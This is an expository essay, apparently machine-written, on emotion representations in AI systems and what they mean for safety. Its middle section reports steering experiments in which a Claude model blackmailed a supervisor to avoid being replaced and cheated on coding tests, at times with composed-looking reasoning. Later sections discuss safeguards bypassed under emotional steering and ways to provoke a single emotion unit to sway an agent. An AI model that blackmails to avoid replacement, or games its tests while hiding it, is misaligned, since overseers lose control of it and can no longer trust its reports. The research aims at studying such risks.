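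One reason to doubt that appraisal is a separate stage is that the directions for appraisals and emotions still overlap at layer 9, so adding "pleasantness" also adds some "joy" directly. The researchers removed the overlap among appraisals, but not between appraisals and emotions. The case for a separate stage would be stronger if they removed that overlap too and "joy" still rose in later layers.

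### Desperation and calm in Claude

The emotion directions in Claude are arranged much as psychologists arrange human emotions. The axis along which they differ most correlates with people's ratings of pleasantness (0.81), and the next axis correlates with ratings of arousal (0.66). Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, since they think simple statistics about emotion words might show the same structure.

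The directions also influence the model's stated preferences among activities. The researchers had it choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64 and converted the choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Steering with the "blissful" direction while the model processed an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303.

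They then tested harmful behaviour. In one fictional scenario, the model works as a company's email assistant, learns it is about to be replaced, and can blackmail the person in charge. In a second kind of test, it has to write code that passes a set of checks, but no honest solution can pass them all. The model can admit this or cheat. The table shows how often it blackmailed or cheated at a steering strength of 0.05, meaning the added vector was 5% as long as a typical activation.

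| Steering | Blackmail, one scenario | Cheating, one coding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven coding tasks and at twice that strength, cheating rose from about 5% when the researchers suppressed "desperate" to about 70% when they boosted it. Cheating fell from about 65% when they suppressed "calm" to about 10% when they boosted it. General disruption of the model would not explain these results, because steering of the same strength had opposite effects depending on its direction.

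The blackmail figures come from an early, unreleased version of the model, because the final version identified the scenario as a test so often that it didn't blackmail anyone. The paper reports the 22% figure for a single scenario, but Anthropic's summary reports it for a set of scenarios, so it isn't clear how typical that scenario was.

Some effects were hard to predict from the emotion's name. Steering towards anger increased blackmail only up to a strength of about 0.025. At higher strengths, the model lashed out and revealed the secret it could have used as a threat. Steering away from nervousness also increased blackmail, apparently by removing hesitation. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced it, so the effect doesn't depend only on whether an emotion is pleasant. Steering towards "calm", "happy" or "loving" made the model more likely to agree with users who were wrong,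 and steering away from them made it harsher.

Steering can also change behaviour without changing the tone of the model's writing. In one coding task, the model cheated under "desperate" steering while its written reasoning stayed composed, so someone reading only the text would have missed the cause.

These directions mostly reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the words the model is processing or about to write, whether it belongs to the user, the assistant or a character in a story. They don't hold an intensity that decays slowly, as the fear unit in Cathexis does. Sofroniew and colleagues trained another probe to find a lasting emotional state, including emotions that a speaker was hiding. It did well on held-out dialogues like those it was trained on, but on ordinary documents it responded to passages with little emotional content. They conclude that any lasting state probably takes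 a form their probes can't detect, or that the model retrieves earlier emotions through attention when needed.

The researchers call their findings "functional emotions" and say that these do not imply subjective experience. They add that the model has no heartbeat or hormones, and that it uses the same directions to represent everyone's emotions, whereas a person feels only their own. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) likewise interprets the results as evidence of emotion concepts, not of complete artificial emotions.

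### More is not always better

In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (April 2026), Sun, Li and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B along valence, arousal and dominance instead of named emotions. They gave the model pairs of prompts with the same task but different emotional labels, and used a sparse autoencoder to find the features that changed most. They then steered with these features on a scale from −10 to +10.

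The tasks included logic, programming, mathematics, story writing and resisting harmful requests. The researchers also built an agent with separate modules for planning, deciding and carrying out a plan. The table shows the relative improvement over the neutral setting and lists the best setting where a single one applied throughout.

| Outcome | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in logic, code and mathematics | 3.4%, positive or near neutral | 4.7%, at +3 | up to 14.5%, depending on difficulty |
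| Fewer unsafe outputs | 52.7%, at −3 | 21.7%, at −3 | 68.3%, at +6 |
| Agent's overall success | 16.0%, at −3 | 16.7%, at +3 | 28.0%, at +3 |

These percentages are relative gains, so they look larger than the absolute changes. In one check on logic questions, accuracy rose 3.2 percentage points, from 57.5% to 60.7%, which Sun and colleagues report as a 5.6% gain. Choosing the best of several settings after seeing the results also tends to exaggerate the benefit.

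Accuracy usually peaked at a moderate emotion setting and fell towards both extremes. The best setting depended on the task and on the part of the agent. Mildly negative valence helped the agent make workable plans, while mildly positive valence helped it pick the best answer. Emotion had the least effect on carrying out the plan.

When Sun and colleagues steered with random features instead of emotional ones, the gap between the best and worst accuracy on logic questions across the valence settings fell from 34.1% of the average to 3.4%. The emotional features therefore do more than add noise, but they may represent something broader than emotion, such as caution or how long the model keeps reasoning.

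The safety result for dominance is the least convincing because, at +6, the model gave many generic refusals, which are safe but unhelpful. Sun and colleagues report broadly similar trends in a second model, gpt-oss-20B, except that highly confident or excited states could get past its safeguards.

### Looking for competition inside the model

Several emotion directions are often active at once in Claude. When a user wrote a confused message that might have been a sign of illness, "afraid" was active while the model considered that possibility, and "loving" was active while it planned a patient reply. But directions can be active together without competing. Some also represent different people's emotions, since Claude has separate directions for the emotions of the current speaker and of the other speaker.

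Opposed directions are no better evidence that emotions inhibit each other. Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the average across all emotions from each emotion's own average, so the resulting directions add up to zero and some must point away from others. If their list had contained only joy and fear, the two directions would have been exact opposites in any model. More joy would then have meant less fear by definition, even without the kind of inhibition Velásquez built into Cathexis.

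In the image study, steering towards one emotion suppressed competing emotions in all three models tested. This looks more like Minsky's cross-exclusion, but when a model has to output a single emotion word, making one word more likely always makes the others less likely. To show cross-exclusion, researchers would have to find the suppression in the activations, before the model outputs a word.

A better test would steer with two emotions together. Suppose a model has to say whether a character beside a dog flees, approaches or waits, and considers all three equally likely without steering. With invented numbers, fear adds 3 to the model's score for fleeing and 2.1 to its score for waiting, while anger adds 3 for approaching and 1.5 for waiting. The model turns scores into probabilities in the usual way, by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The combined result then depends on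 how the emotions interact:

| Steering | Flee | Approach | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear only | 69% | 3% | 28% |
| Anger only | 4% | 79% | 18% |
| Both, if their effects add | 26% | 26% | 48% |
| Both, if they cancel | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Both, if fear is slightly ahead and takes over | 69% | 3% | 28% |

If the effects add, the model will usually choose to wait, which neither emotion favours most. The weighted sum in the earlier voting example works the same way. But directions for politeness or for writing in French might also add, and few people would call those voters. Researchers would therefore need to test pairs of concepts unrelated to emotion too, and show that emotions interact differently.

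An abrupt switch from approaching to fleeing, with little waiting in between, as the researchers gradually raised fear and lowered anger would be stronger evidence for competing units. If the units compete, raising fear should also reduce the anger reading in later layers by more than the overlap between the two directions can explain. The anger reading should recover if the researchers disable the part of the model responsible for that reduction.

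Researchers could also test whether the winning emotion tends to stay in control, as it does under cross-exclusion. They would steer the model towards either fear or anger during the early part of a text, then apply the same mixture of both to the rest. The words would have to be identical each time, because an angry sentence the model had already written might itself lead it to continue angrily. If the early winner still determined the model's choice, the outcome would depend on the competition's history as well as the current mixture.

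Existing experiments come close to this test but do not carry it out. Sofroniew and colleagues steered with one emotion at a time in their main experiments. Sun and colleagues' formula can add valence, arousal and dominance together, but they report results for each separately. Tak and colleagues combined two appraisals, pleasantness and other people's responsibility. They write in the text that this produced pride without increasing joy, but in a figure caption that it produced joy. Appraisal theory would predict joy, since people usually feel proud of what they have done themselves.

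Before combining emotions, researchers would also have to measure each one's effect at several strengths. Steering Claude toward anger increased blackmail at low strengths and reduced it at higher ones. If adding fear to anger reduced blackmail, the two emotions might be competing, or the extra steering might just have left the model unable to plan.

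## What tests show about whether these systems have emotions

Steering Claude towards "desperate" made it cheat more often, so that direction in its activations can affect what the model does. Whether this amounts to having an emotion depends on what the phrase means. Someone who says that a robot or program has emotions could be making any of four claims, each of which needs its own evidence and its own comparison:

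| Claim | Evidence needed | Useful control |
|---|---|---|
| It looks emotional | observers see the intended emotion | the same face or text without the emotion mechanism |
| It predicts human emotion | its output matches people's reactions to the same events | a simpler formula with the same inputs |
| Its emotion mechanism improves control | the agent does better with the mechanism than without it | an equally complex mechanism that has nothing to do with emotion |
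| It feels something | no agreed test | none agreed |

A system can meet one of these standards without meeting the others. A cartoon character can look sad without having any internal states, and a spreadsheet could forecast how disappointed voters will be without feeling disappointment.

### Looking emotional

People recognised Kismet's expressions far more often than chance, and Project Riley's 17 testers mostly found its replies empathetic. Neither test included a version without competing emotions for comparison, and people readily see emotion even in things that have no emotion mechanism. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box. All but one described the shapes as living beings, and many thought the large triangle was a bully.

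Developers of virtual characters have often asked people how "believable" a character is. Gratch and Marsella (2004), in *Evaluating a General Model of Emotional Appraisal and Coping*, object that the word has no agreed definition and that researchers usually leave participants to interpret it. In one health application, people found a cartoon highly believable although its designers had deliberately made it unrealistic. Gratch and Marsella suggest testing something more specific, such as whether a character's emotional display influences onlookers' judgements as a person's would.

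To test whether the emotion mechanism helps make a robot seem emotional, researchers could have some participants meet a robot that replays the expressions from someone else's session. Its face would be just as expressive, but at the wrong times. If people found the live robot more emotional, the timing would matter, although a few simple rules might produce the same timing.

### Predicting human emotion

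EMA's developers, Gratch and Marsella, have compared it with people several times. In 2004, they used a questionnaire that describes a situation as it unfolds, such as an argument with a boss, and asks people how they would feel and cope. For a loss that the agent might still reverse, they set the chance of success at 66%, then 33%, and finally 0% or 100%. They later described EMA as consistent with people's answers. This agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they chose the probabilities partly to fit the questionnaire's expected pattern, and the respondents were only imagining the events.

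Gratch, Marsella and colleagues (2009), in *Assessing the validity of appraisal-based models of emotion*, studied people in a real situation, a game of Battleship, in which players guess where their opponent has hidden ships. They recruited 107 people and analysed the data from 101. Each player's opponent was secretly working for the researchers and could see the player's board through a hidden camera, so the researchers controlled who won. At the start, middle and end of the game, players rated their emotions from 0 to 100. They also rated how much they wanted to win and how likely they thought they were to win.

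The researchers divided the players into four groups by how much they wanted to win, and tested which formulas fitted the groups' average emotions. One formula multiplied the importance of winning by its probability (or by the probability of losing, for fear and sadness). Another added the two, as Cathexis and FLAME do. A score of 1 would be a perfect fit:

| Formula | Joy | Sadness | Hope | Fear |
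|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Add | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The fear ratings show why multiplication did better. Among players who were losing, average fear was 25.6 for those who most wanted to win and 3.6 for those who cared least. Once the game was over, players reported no fear, however much they had wanted to win. In an additive formula, wanting to win more would add the same amount of fear at every stage.

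Formulas based on the latest change in probability, like the one in Soar-Emote, did worse than predicting the average emotion. Other studies have found that such changes matter in one-off gambles. In a game that unfolds gradually, the size of the change depends on whether the modeller measures it from the last move, the last ship or the start.

These results favour EMA's formula for hope and fear, but not its rule for joy and sadness. EMA produces joy only when a good outcome is certain, whereas players felt more joy as winning became more likely. The researchers suggest that players enjoyed sinking each ship, which EMA could represent as a subgoal. This is plausible, but they didn't ask players about individual ships. They also fitted each formula's parameters to the group averages, so the scores don't show how well EMA would predict a new player's emotions.

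In *The Appraisal Equivalence Hypothesis* (2015), Gratch, Cheng and Marsella tested the bolder prediction that people feel the same in two situations if they appraise them in the same way. They rigged Battleship for 49 people and a computer game called MouseWars for another 78, so that each player took the lead and then fell back to a tie. EMA predicted that hope and joy would rise and then return to their starting levels. Hope rose by 10.3 points and then fell by 15.9 in Battleship, and rose by 8.2 and then fell by 8.5 in MouseWars. Joy followed a similar pattern, although two of its four changes only approached statistical significance.

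Neither game showed a significant difference between the start and the later tie, but a study of 49 people can easily miss a small difference. The players' own appraisals also complicate the result. In Battleship, their average estimate of the chance of winning fell from 62% at the start to 56% at the tie, while their average rating of its importance rose from 59 to 75. Multiplying these averages gives 36.6 and 42.0, so hope should have been about 15% higher at the tie, but it was 5.6 points lower. In MouseWars, the products are almost identical, at 42.2 and 42.1. Multiplying averages is only a rough check, but it is fairer than a comparison based on the true odds because EMA is supposed to appraise what the agent believes.

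A much simpler program might have done as well in these games. Gratch and colleagues turned off EMA's coping strategies for the test and acknowledged that probability and importance alone might explain the results. Economists would call the product of those two numbers an expected value, a concept that doesn't involve emotion. To show that the rest of EMA is needed to explain people's emotions, researchers would have to vary control or blame while keeping probability and importance fixed.

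### Improving control

Gadanho and Hallam (2001), in *Robot Learning Driven by Emotions*, compared emotional and non-emotional robots in a simulated survival task. Each robot had to maintain its energy in an environment with obstacles and energy sources, and learned from rewards when to use each of its built-in behaviours. In an earlier simulation of a simple foraging task, the same researchers found that emotions did not work as direct rewards, but that using them to adjust the learning system looked promising.

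The non-emotional robot is a necessary control, but removing the emotions also removes whatever information they carry. If fear makes a robot reconsider its behaviour after a collision, the researchers should also test a robot that reconsiders after every collision without computing any fear. If the two robots did equally well, the benefit would come from reconsidering at the right time.

Scheutz's *Architectural Roles of Affect and How to Evaluate Them in Artificial Agents* summarises about a decade of simulations in which agents had to find food, survive and reproduce. Random mutations changed how an agent's internal signals affected its movements. In one series, agents evolved to move towards food and water more strongly when they needed them. In another, they evolved signals that drove them away from other agents and obstacles, but none that drove them towards either. Scheutz therefore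 calls the evolved states "fear-like" and says that "anger-like" states did not evolve. He chose these names after seeing what the states did, whereas Velásquez named his units in advance.

Other simulations compared these agents with agents that could plan routes. Simple planning did not help, especially once Scheutz accounted for the extra processing it needed. When agents competed for food, some kept a tally of the conflicts they had won and lost and used it to decide whether to give way. More of these agents survived than of any other kind, including agents with a general tendency towards anxiety or conflict. The most successful mechanism therefore had no emotional name, although a designer could have called the tally "confidence" and reported the result as a success for emotion. The losing agents had fixed tendencies, however, so the result may show only that it helps to remember past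 conflicts.

Scheutz argues that emotion should help most when time and computing power are scarce, so he compares agents by dividing their performance by the resources they use. If 80 of 100 planning agents survive using 40 units each, and 60 of 100 emotional agents survive using 20, the ratios are 2 and 3, and the emotional design scores higher. But a design that uses 2 units and keeps only 10 agents alive would score 5, higher than both. The ratio is therefore useful only for comparing designs that already perform well enough. Scheutz also says that most of his simulations used a rough overall figure for resources, without separating what it takes to have a mechanism from what it takes to run it.

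His example of a robot that asks people for directions shows how close a mood can be to ordinary bookkeeping. The robot has a positive mood P and a negative mood N, each between 0 and 1. A failure moves N part of the way towards 1, and a success does the same for P. The robot then calculates:

value of asking = (1 + P² − N²) × chance of success × benefit − cost

Suppose the chance is 0.5, the benefit 10 and the cost 2, and each failure moves N halfway to 1. For comparison, a second robot has no mood and estimates its chance of success from a tally that starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. If nobody understands either robot, and moods don't fade between attempts, the values are:

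| Failures so far | Negative mood | Value with mood | Value with tally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.75 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.88 | −0.83 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −1.39 | −0.33 |

The robot with a mood gives up after three failures, and the one with a tally gives up after three or four. With a mood, the robot doesn't need a separate record for each action, but dropping a box also makes it less willing to ask for directions. This helps only if both actions would fail for the same reason, such as a faulty sensor. Scheutz regards such moods as a substitute for better information about the chance of success.

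Dulberg and colleagues' experiments with a separate learner for each bodily need support the same conclusion. Competition between the learners helped the agents explore, and none of the learners was labelled as an emotion.

### What a name adds

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott warned his fellow AI researchers about naming parts of a program after mental abilities. A programmer who calls the main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate. McDermott suggested calling it something like "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood. Applying this test to Cathexis would mean renaming its fear unit "G0034" and asking what in its inputs, effects and connections justifies calling it fear.

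Renaming the unit would not change how Simon the Toddler behaves, because Cathexis uses only the unit's numbers. In Project Riley, replacing "Fear" with "G0034" in the prompts would probably change the language model's answers, because the model has learned what people mean by "fear". The name is part of how such a system works, which shows that the model can use the concept of fear, as a novelist does when writing about a frightened character.

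Scheutz (2002), in *Agents with or without Emotions?*, made a similar criticism of emotional agents, citing examples that include Cathexis and Breazeal's statement that her robot "has several emotion processes". He wanted researchers to explain what kind of state they had built, why it deserved its label, and how it differed from other states with the same label. In his view, designers often said that psychology had "inspired" a system without showing how much of the original theory remained in it. He also complained that Velásquez had combined ideas from several theorists without showing that they were compatible.

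Scheutz argues that many mental concepts make sense only for certain kinds of system. A system can't forget unless it has a memory, and it can't be disappointed unless it can imagine a better outcome and compare it with what happened. A program might have a state called "disappointment" that always leads to one called "sadness", but if it can't imagine alternatives, its states only follow the order in which people experience the emotions they are named after. The program would also react wrongly when circumstances changed, for instance by becoming sad even if the better outcome had never been possible.

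Scheutz thinks researchers should define each emotion by what it does in a specified class of systems, and then check whether a given machine belongs to that class. He does not rule out that machines can have emotions.

### If the causal role is enough

Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role, so on their view a robot is afraid if it has a state that does what fear does. *On the Possibility of Robots Having Emotions* (Hamilton, 2014), a philosophy thesis, applies this view to Kismet and to Leonardo, a later robot with arms and a body. Leonardo learns to copy a person's facial expression. Making the expression puts the robot into the matching emotional state, which it uses to infer what the person feels.

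Hamilton relies on Scherer's theory, which doesn't require all five components of emotion to change at once. He argues that both robots have every component except feeling, and that this is enough for emotion. Kismet, for example, evaluates a toy, moves its ears and eyes, prepares to approach or withdraw, and shows its state on its face.

The count is slightly too high, because Kismet's "bodily changes" are mainly movements of its ears, eyes, mouth and neck, which also make up its expressions. Counting them once leaves three components, still a majority. A bigger problem is that a modern car may also qualify. When its sensors detect an imminent crash, it evaluates the danger, tightens the seat belts, prepares to brake and flashes its hazard lights. A functionalist can say that the car has a very simple kind of fear, or can require more, such as effects on memory and the ability to weigh the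 danger against other goals. Either answer is consistent, but the second means that counting components isn't enough.

The neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs objects that emotions without feelings would be limited and liable to break down. He argues that feelings let people monitor their own state and understand other people's. They also help to identify an emotion, because the same behaviour can have different causes, as when someone cries after losing a pet or winning the lottery. Hamilton replies that observers can combine behaviour with expressions and internal changes, and that some philosophers accept unconscious emotions. He adds that Kismet's emotions regulate its behaviour without conscious monitoring.

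Hamilton and Scheutz reach different conclusions, but both define emotions by their function. Scheutz also distinguishes having an emotion from having a feeling and from being aware of either. They disagree about how much a designer must show before using the word "emotion". This disagreement makes little difference to predicting what Kismet will do, since both would describe the same mechanism.

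### Why competition, votes and self-reports don't reveal feeling

Competition is too common to be a sign of feeling. Policies also competed in the W-learning web server, and few people would conclude that the server can suffer. Voting isn't better evidence. A committee can vote to express regret without creating any regret beyond what its members feel, and in Project Riley it is an open question whether the members feel anything.

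Language models can also say that they have feelings. They learn from text in which people describe their emotions, so they can write "I'm afraid" whether or not they feel fear. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call this the gaming problem, in which a system trained on human behaviour can reproduce the signs of feeling without having what normally causes them. A model's denials are equally weak evidence, because developers can train it to deny having feelings.

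People's reports are fallible too. Hamilton describes experiments in which researchers secretly swapped the option a participant had chosen. Most participants didn't notice, and some gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Still, when a friend says she is frightened, we have another reason to believe her, because she has the same kind of brain and body as we do. A language model's report lacks that support.

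Researchers could test a model's reports about its emotions by changing one of its internal emotion directions and checking whether the reports change too. They would have to ensure that the model couldn't infer the change from the tone of its own earlier words. If its reports still tracked the change, that would show that the model has some access to its internal state. It would not by itself show that the model feels emotions, since a fuel gauge also reports a car's internal state accurately.

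### Indicators of consciousness

Because a system's words are poor evidence, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, looked at how systems work. They derived 14 "indicator properties" from scientific theories of consciousness and asked which AI systems had them. As a working assumption, they accepted computational functionalism, the view that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness. They concluded that no system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that had the indicators. Their conclusion about the systems of 2023 may not hold for later ones.

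Some of the indicators come from global workspace theory, which holds that the brain has many specialised processes and that a person becomes conscious of whatever enters a limited workspace that all of them can access. These indicators include parallel specialised processes, a limited workspace and the broadcast of its contents to all the processes.

The architectures with competing emotions match parts of this list. Kismet's emotion processes run in parallel, but the winner takes control of behaviour without making its information available to the others. EMA's processes share a causal interpretation, which Gratch and Marsella compare to a blackboard, but there is no fixed limit on what this interpretation can hold. Project Riley's agents all read one another's answers, but the answers don't compete for a place in the discussion. A winner-take-all rule therefore differs from a global workspace,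 although both involve competition.

Another indicator is agency, which means that the system learns from feedback and pursues goals, especially by responding flexibly when those goals compete. Dulberg and colleagues' agents arguably meet it, since they learned to balance four needs. But they operated in a small grid and had nothing like a workspace, so few people would think them conscious. A programmer could probably write a tiny program that satisfies almost any single indicator, which is why Butlin and colleagues treat the indicators as evidence to consider together.

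In *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), Butlin, Long and colleagues present 14 indicators as a way to adjust how likely someone thinks it is that a system is conscious. How high that estimate can go depends on the person's views about computation. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that computation is enough for consciousness, and is sure that a machine can't be conscious otherwise. Even if a system has all 14 indicators, their estimate can't rise above 20% unless they also become more confident that computation is enough.

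Some critics, including supporters of integrated information theory, reject the assumption that running the right program is enough for consciousness. They hold that consciousness depends on a system's physical causal structure. On their view, an ordinary computer has almost no consciousness whatever program it runs, so even a perfect simulation of a conscious brain would feel next to nothing.

Others hold that feeling requires a living body. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), argues that the brain's computations may be inseparable from its living material. He connects feelings with how the brain predicts and regulates the condition of a body that has to keep itself alive. If he is right, Simon the Toddler's hunger lacks what matters most for feeling, because it is only a number on a computer and Simon has no cells that will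 die if he doesn't eat. Two of the critics Hamilton discusses take related positions. Michael Arbib thinks robots lack the "heat" of emotion because they have no basis in biological evolution, and Rosemarie Velik thinks they would need something like human internal organs.

Functionalists ask what the living body contributes to feeling. If the body matters because it regulates itself, a robot could also predict and control its own battery charge and temperature, and damage could have lasting consequences for it. If the chemistry itself matters, critics need to explain why the same regulation would be felt in cells but not in silicon. Observation has not settled the question, because every creature that people generally agree is conscious is alive and also has a brain that processes information.

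## What emotional architectures mean for AI safety

Emotion units can make a system safer or more dangerous whether or not it feels anything. Designers might hope that a record of the units' votes will make the system's decisions understandable, that a fear unit will stop dangerous actions, or that having several units will keep the system from pursuing one goal regardless of the consequences. Each benefit depends on conditions that designers can check.

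### Reading the votes

In a program that adds up numbers, the record of the vote is the computation itself, so anyone can repeat it with one unit missing. The agent beside the dog waited under the weighted sum, with fear at 0.70, enjoyment at 0.60 and anger at 0.40. Removing one unit at a time gives:

| Unit removed | Flee | Approach | Wait | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.05 | wait |
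| Fear | 0 | 1.00 | 0.56 | approach |
| Enjoyment | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.69 | flee |
| Anger | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.85 | wait |

Fear kept the agent from approaching, enjoyment kept it from fleeing, and removing anger made no difference. If the log had named only the strongest emotion, a reader would have attributed the behaviour to fear alone. Even the full table doesn't show why fear was at 0.70, so a useful log also has to record what raised and lowered each intensity.

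Project Riley's log is easier to read but less reliable. Users can download the whole discussion and the model settings, and Ortigoso and colleagues argue that voting with justifications makes the system more explainable. But the model that writes the final reply may base its advice on the user's question instead of the votes.

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) measured how often this kind of gap occurs in 12 models on four sets of tasks. In each task, a fixed rule links an intermediate structure to the answer. In one, a model marks the items of a chemistry rubric as true or false and then gives the student's score. The researchers edited the rubric and asked for the score again.

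On fact-checking, the models' verdicts agreed with their own checklists about 72% of the time, but agreed both before and after an edit only about 49% of the time. The average drop was 18 to 23 percentage points on three of the four sets. Larger models were not always better. The largest, with 235 billion parameters, fell from 74% to 16% on a task that involved tracing computer code. The models also followed edits that introduced a mistake more readily than edits that corrected one, which limits how reliably people can correct a decision by correcting the log.

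Stronger instructions helped only a little, but the problem largely disappeared when the model passed the structure to an external tool that computed the answer. None of the tasks involved emotions or voting, but the result is still a good reason for designers to have ordinary code count the votes and send the winning answer to the user unchanged.

### Changing one vote

Researchers can test whether a vote affects behaviour by changing it and rerunning the rest of the system. Related methods already exist. *ARGORA* (2026) deletes the link between one argument and the claim it bears on, then recalculates the decision. *Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces one step in an agent's reasoning with a contradictory one and reruns everything after it.

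For Project Riley, the test could work like this:

1. Save the five candidate answers and the votes.
2. Run the final synthesis 100 times with the original votes, to measure how much the reply varies by chance.
3. Flip or remove one deciding vote, along with its justification, and run the synthesis another 100 times.
4. Have people who haven't seen the votes record what each reply advises.

Suppose Fear, Sadness and Disgust vote for backing away from the dog, while Joy and Anger vote for throwing a stick. If Disgust's vote is flipped, throwing a stick wins 3 to 2. If the reply recommends backing away in 95 of 100 runs with the original votes and in 90 of 100 with the flipped vote, flipping the vote changed the advice in only about 5% of runs, so the vote log is a poor explanation of the advice. If the count instead fell from 95 to 10, the vote would explain most of the advice.

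Flipping one vote in a 4–1 result shouldn't change the winner, so researchers would need to use close votes or flip several at once. The test also covers only the ballot, and Fear may already have changed the other agents' answers during the discussion. To measure that influence, researchers would have to remove Fear at the start and rerun the process.

### Voters that make the same mistakes

A unanimous vote is strong evidence that a decision is safe only if the voters tend to make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven model families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. He estimated how many independent voters the panel was worth:

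effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of voters and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine voters and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to only 2.18 independent votes. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent voters of the same quality. By the same formula, five voters with that correlation would be equivalent to 1.95 independent votes.

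Project Riley's five emotions share a single model, so their errors may be even more alike. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), researchers had models predict each person's vote five times. Claude gave the same answer all five times for more than 99% of the people, and Llama did for 84% to 90%. Asking the same model again therefore removes few of its errors.

Different prompts help somewhat. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) compared the errors of an advocate, a domain expert and a sceptic on six datasets. The advocate's errors had a correlation of 0.86 with the expert's and 0.52 with the sceptic's, and the latter correlation was below 0.4 on two of the datasets. A Fear prompt might likewise lead an agent to notice problems that the others miss. But in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth only 3.51 independent ones, and varying the prompt style did not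 eliminate their shared errors.

Discussion can make agents' votes even less independent. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), three agents that debated for twelve rounds were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when each agent reconsidered its answer alone. A panel that agrees after a long discussion may therefore provide little more evidence than one agent.

Giving the voters different information may work better than giving them different personalities. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) recommends this after a study of 50 opinion questions, in which agents with the same context kept their initial choice in 92% to 97% of comparisons. The recommendation is untested. A designer could give fear its own sensors, as Cathexis does, or let only the Fear agent read reports of past accidents.

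### Brakes and vetoes

A fear unit can make an agent less likely to take dangerous actions by giving them low scores. Something similar may happen inside Claude, where steering the model away from nervousness made blackmail more common. But a low score is only one influence on the decision. In Project Riley, Fear has one vote in five, so the other emotions can overrule it however serious the danger is.

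The Fear agent may also drop its objection before the vote. In one debate setup in *SLMJury* (2026), when three agents initially disagreed, incorrect peers persuaded the correct agent to change its answer in 35% to 40% of cases. A designer can guard against this by recording Fear's objection before the discussion starts. The choice of model also matters. The models in Project Riley lost caution along with their safety training, and a prompt to act afraid has to make up for some of that loss.

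A veto is harder to overrule but blocks more harmless actions. Suppose each of five units objects to 80% of dangerous actions and 10% of safe ones. The results depend both on the rule and on whether the units make the same mistakes:

| Rule | Dangerous actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Three objections block an action, independent errors | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| One objection blocks an action, independent errors | 0.03% | 41% |
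| Either rule, identical errors | 20% | 10% |

If the units' errors are independent, the veto stops almost every dangerous action but also blocks two in five safe ones. If their errors are identical, the five units behave like one and the choice of rule makes no difference. Real systems fall in between. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) describes a statistical model, fitted to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks, that could select a suitable number of objections to require in new cases, depending on how bad it would be to wrongly allow or wrongly block something. A designer could use this method to decide whether one objection from Fear should be enough to block an action.

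A system with a veto also needs a safe fallback, because doing nothing can cause harm. If the Fear unit vetoed every reply in an emergency chatbot, someone in a burning building would get no advice. The program could instead show the official evacuation instructions or connect the user to a person. The veto doesn't protect against dangers that the Fear unit fails to detect.

### Several goals instead of one

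Competing units may keep an agent from sacrificing everything to a single goal, because each unit pushes harder as its own concern gets worse, as in Dulberg and colleagues' agents with a separate learner for each bodily need. This balance fails if one unit's values can grow without limit. Conflict between units also protects people only from harms that at least one unit counts against an action. Suppose a coding agent can pass its tests only by cheating. Fear of failure, anger at the obstacle and enjoyment of success could all favour cheating, and adding more units of this kind would only increase the majority.

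Units that share an instruction have the same weakness. If the prompts for all five of Riley's emotions included an instruction to keep the user talking, the emotions might disagree about how to do it but not about whether to. Dulberg and colleagues' agents had no harmful shortcuts available, so their success does not show whether having several learners makes an agent less likely to take one. A better test would offer the same harmful shortcut to an agent with one learner and an agent with several, and count how often each takes it.

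### Inputs that excite one unit

Someone who can influence a single unit may be able to change the decision. With the scores above, the agent waits when its anger is 0.40 but approaches the dog once its anger passes 0.50. A person who wanted the agent to get bitten would only need to taunt it a little, without reducing its fear or deceiving it about the dog. Under winner-take-all, the taunts would have to raise its anger above 0.70, the level of its fear.

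A description of frightened people can be enough to provoke an emotion in a language-model agent. In a controlled test in *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents*, agents read a description of an alarmed crowd and rated their own state on a scale from −1 (awful) to +1 (great). An agent with an anxious personality gave a rating of −0.60, while one with a stable personality gave −0.20. An attacker who knew an agent's personality description could therefore choose the emotion easiest to provoke.

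Smoothing weakens such attacks. The simulation in the same paper moves an agent's emotion only halfway towards each new rating, so one false alarm would take the anxious agent from 0 to −0.30 and a second to −0.45. But smoothing delays the response to real danger by the same amount. A designer could instead limit how much any one source can raise an emotion, and require a second source to confirm the threat before the agent does anything drastic.

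### Alarm that spreads between agents

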